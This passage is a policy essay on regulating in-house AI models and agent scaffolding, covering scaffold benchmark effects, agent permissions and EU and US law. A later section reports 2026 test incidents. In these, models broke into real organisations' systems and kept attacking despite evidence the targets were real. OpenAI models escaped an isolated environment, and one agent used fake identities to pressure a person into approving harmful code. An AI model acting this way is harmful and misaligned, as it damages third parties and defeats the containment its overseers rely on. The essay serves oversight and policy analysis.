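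Security is a more difficult objection. A foreign government might want an in-house model more than any public one, and every official who receives its weights or test results creates another opportunity for theft. Examiners could reduce this risk by studying the model on the company's own computers instead of taking copies. The risk of theft is also a reason to regulate. Kwon and Casper point out that strong protection, such as keeping a model on computers with no internet connection, costs money and slows work down, so companies in a race have an incentive to skip it.

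Rules could also interfere with useful research. Safety researchers sometimes need a model without safeguards to find out what it can do, and they may train a deceptive model to study deception. A law that required every in-house model to meet the standards for a public product would make this work much harder. Lawmakers could avoid most of the damage by exempting isolated experiments and applying the rules once a model can change the company's working code, launch large training runs or reach outside systems. Inspectors could check which permissions a model had, in case a company described ordinary work as an experiment.

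The American Enterprise Institute prefers mandatory transparency to detailed safety rules, because AI changes too quickly for such rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, supports a similar approach in which companies design their own safeguards and governments verify their claims. The report's case is reasonable where officials lack the evidence to choose a particular safeguard, but it depends on verification, and SB 53 currently provides very little of that for in-house models.

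Regulators may not have enough experts who can understand test results, judge whether a model's permissions are safe and notice what a company has left out. AI companies compete for the same people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. But if Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that only five to ten American companies develop frontier models, a small team of well-paid examiners could visit all of them regularly.

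## Agent scaffolding

Examiners inside an AI company would need to check more than the model, because what an agent can do also depends on its scaffolding. A model that can only read someone's email might reveal a private message. If it can also make payments, it could buy something its user never wanted. An agent that saves a false note to memory on Monday may still act on it on Friday.

### The same model with different scaffolding

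*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same questions under three kinds of scaffolding. The questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of work. In the simplest scaffolding, a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The third makes the model write a full plan before it can use any tools. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffolding for four of the models on the harder questions.

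| Model | Counting faulty runs as wrong | Leaving faulty runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Most of the faulty runs came from a software bug that affected Anthropic's models under the two more elaborate scaffolds, so the first column probably understates the gap for Claude. The simplest scaffold also used different tools, so the gap may come partly from the tools and partly from how the scaffold organised the work, and a regulator would care about both.

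On the harder questions, Opus gained more from elaborate scaffolding than Anthropic's two weaker models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolding. If more capable models continue to gain more from scaffolding, better models will not make it less important to regulators.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes a case where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. A company can therefore sometimes limit what an agent can do without making it less useful.

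A regulator could also underestimate a model by testing it with the wrong scaffolding. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus did 20.5% better with its maker's scaffolding than with the researchers' general version, though on only ten scenarios. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between model rankings under different scaffolding ranged from 0.15 on one test to 0.85 on another.

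There is less evidence on how scaffolding affects danger than on how it affects ability. Starace cites a study of 62,808 test runs which found that scaffolding had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the test. Some of the scaffolding in that work differed only in the instructions it gave the model, which is a much smaller change than giving an agent a password or internet access.

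### Who builds the scaffolding

Nearly all of the 30 agents in the latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but many other companies build the scaffolding. Thirteen of the agents are business platforms, and nine let customers choose between models from different developers. The companies also set permissions differently. Unlike ChatGPT's agent, Perplexity's Comet browser does not stop for approval before sensitive steps once a user has given it a task. HubSpot's platform requires approval by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and acts without approval.

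Suppose a shop uses such a platform to build an agent that issues refunds, and the agent refunds thousands of orders by mistake. The model's developer did not know that the agent could issue refunds. The platform offered a spending limit, but the shop did not switch it on. The shop could not inspect the model, and a fourth company's tool may have supplied the wrong order data. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the "many hands problem" and argues that making each provider disclose information does not solve it.

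Investigators may not be able to tell whether the model or the scaffolding caused a failure. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared one model, Claude Opus 4.6, under two kinds of scaffolding on tasks that involved running other researchers' code. The model read its answer from an image in 3% of runs with one kind and 31% with the other. The paper concludes that the effects of model and scaffolding "are not cleanly separable".

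Developers disclose little about the safety of their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Nine agents had no documented safeguards against harmful actions, and four had no documented way to stop the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety subjects the researchers looked for. The index covers only public documents, so companies may have done tests they did not publish. It also leaves out agents that companies use only in-house.

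### What the law says about tools and permissions

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

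The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. If a developer adds tools significant enough to require an updated safety report, it must complete a full new risk assessment before offering the change to customers. It must also test models with scaffolding and tools similar to those it expects people to use. These are unusually direct rules on scaffolding, and they predate the break-ins of 2026.

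The voluntary code does not cover companies that build agents with other developers' models. It could require OpenAI to carry out a new assessment if OpenAI gave its own agent a new payment tool. If a shop added the same tool through a business platform, OpenAI would have to act only if it had reason to think the change seriously weakened its case for the model's safety. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns that a model developer's compliance does not cover the agents that businesses build.

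From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, the EU AI Act will require companies that build agents for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, to reassess a system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that they did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. According to the law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, an agent that picks a tool from a documented list is unlikely to count as modified if the company assessed the list beforehand. Gradual changes in an agent's behaviour are harder to classify, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) names them as one of the main problems in applying the act to agents.

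American state laws cover scaffolding less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use compute thresholds, so adding tools to a smaller model cannot bring it under either law. SB 53 includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a possible catastrophic risk, but it has no specific rules on tools or permissions. None of the 26 laws in MultiState's November 2025 list is mainly about what an agent may access.

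### The break-ins during tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the search found in tests that asked models to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the systems of Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left them connected. The models then entered the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the intrusions.

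Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. According to this explanation, the models had followed their instructions and mistaken real computers for simulated ones.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew part of that explanation, which had relied too heavily on the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

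Anthropic's further tests suggest that both the model and the set-up mattered. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. They all had the same set-up, so the difference must come from the models. But when researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue. Anthropic had also switched off the filters it normally puts around its public models, and found that one set of them would have blocked all three original incidents. These are the company's own findings, and METR, an independent AI evaluator, is also investigating.

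If a test set-up failed to isolate the model in 10 of every 1,000 tests, then at the rates above, Mythos 5 would do serious harm in eight of those 10 and a newer model in three. Perfect isolation would prevent all of these, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. However, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, so a company cannot rely on isolation alone.

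Meta and Google later confirmed similar events, and Meta also blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case, in which it had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. One agent used fake online identities to pressure a person into approving harmful code, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026).

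### Headlines and explanations

Most headlines named the model as the actor, including Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The headline on Ortutay's Associated Press story also referred to "bots going rogue". None of the four headlines mentioned a misconfiguration, although Reuters included the testing partner's error in its summary, and Axios and Ortutay explained the faulty set-up in their articles.

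Four headlines are too few to measure the coverage, and a headline has little room for causes. The headlines were also accurate about what had happened. By September, Anthropic was placing more of the blame on the models, which brought its explanation closer to the headlines. Even so, someone who read only the headlines would learn that a model had attacked a company, but not that people had connected the model to the internet by mistake and removed its usual filters.

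### Which layer did lawmakers address?

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would require developers to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down or slow their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and, generally, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop.

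The bill focuses on powerful models and the companies that make them. A shutdown system is part of the software around a model, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time, and Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Limits on what the test computers could reach would have worked without anyone watching.

Other lawmakers asked about the set-up in detail. On 10 August, 22 House members sent Anthropic a letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) asking which "tools, credentials, and network affordances" the models had that a public model would not, and whether Anthropic had checked its partner's test environment. They also asked whether the models' written reasoning was good enough evidence for calling the incidents a harness failure. Anthropic conceded a month later that this evidence was not good enough. The letter cites newspaper reports whose headlines blamed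 the models, so these members asked about the scaffolding despite the dramatic coverage.

The bill may also focus on shutdown because lawmakers can describe a shutdown duty in a sentence, whereas a list of acceptable permissions would be long and soon out of date. So far, the most direct changes to the set-up have been voluntary. Anthropic says it has strengthened its test environments and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

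### Do existing laws already cover agents?

Regulators may not need to write new rules on scaffolding if the law already holds people responsible for what agents do. Victims of a break-in can sue for negligence. Security and privacy rules apply to a company's computers whether an employee or an agent uses them, and a bank remains subject to banking law when it uses an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts agents into nine kinds of use and finds existing European rules that apply to each.

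This is a good argument against a separate licence for every agent, but it is weaker when nobody knows that an agent caused the harm. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered could not have sued over break-ins they had not detected. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT's signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from. Without such a signature, a victim may struggle to prove which agent was responsible, and then which of several companies should pay. The main US criminal law against hacking leaves another gap because it generally requires intent, and a company that believes its test is isolated does not intend to attack anyone.

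Rules for individual agents can also miss harm caused by agents interacting. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that several agents can cause harm together even when no single output is harmful. They say the EU's code recognises this risk but does not explain what developers should do about it.

A modest rule on permissions would make existing laws easier to apply. It could require anyone who gives an agent access to payments, private data or outside computers to record what the agent was allowed to do and keep a log of what it did. The rule would apply to a developer for its own agent and to a shop for an agent it had set up, whereas entity-based regulation of frontier developers would not cover the shop. A small business could not easily build a logging system, so the law could require platforms to include one. The logs would contain private information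 about customers, so companies would have to protect and eventually delete them.
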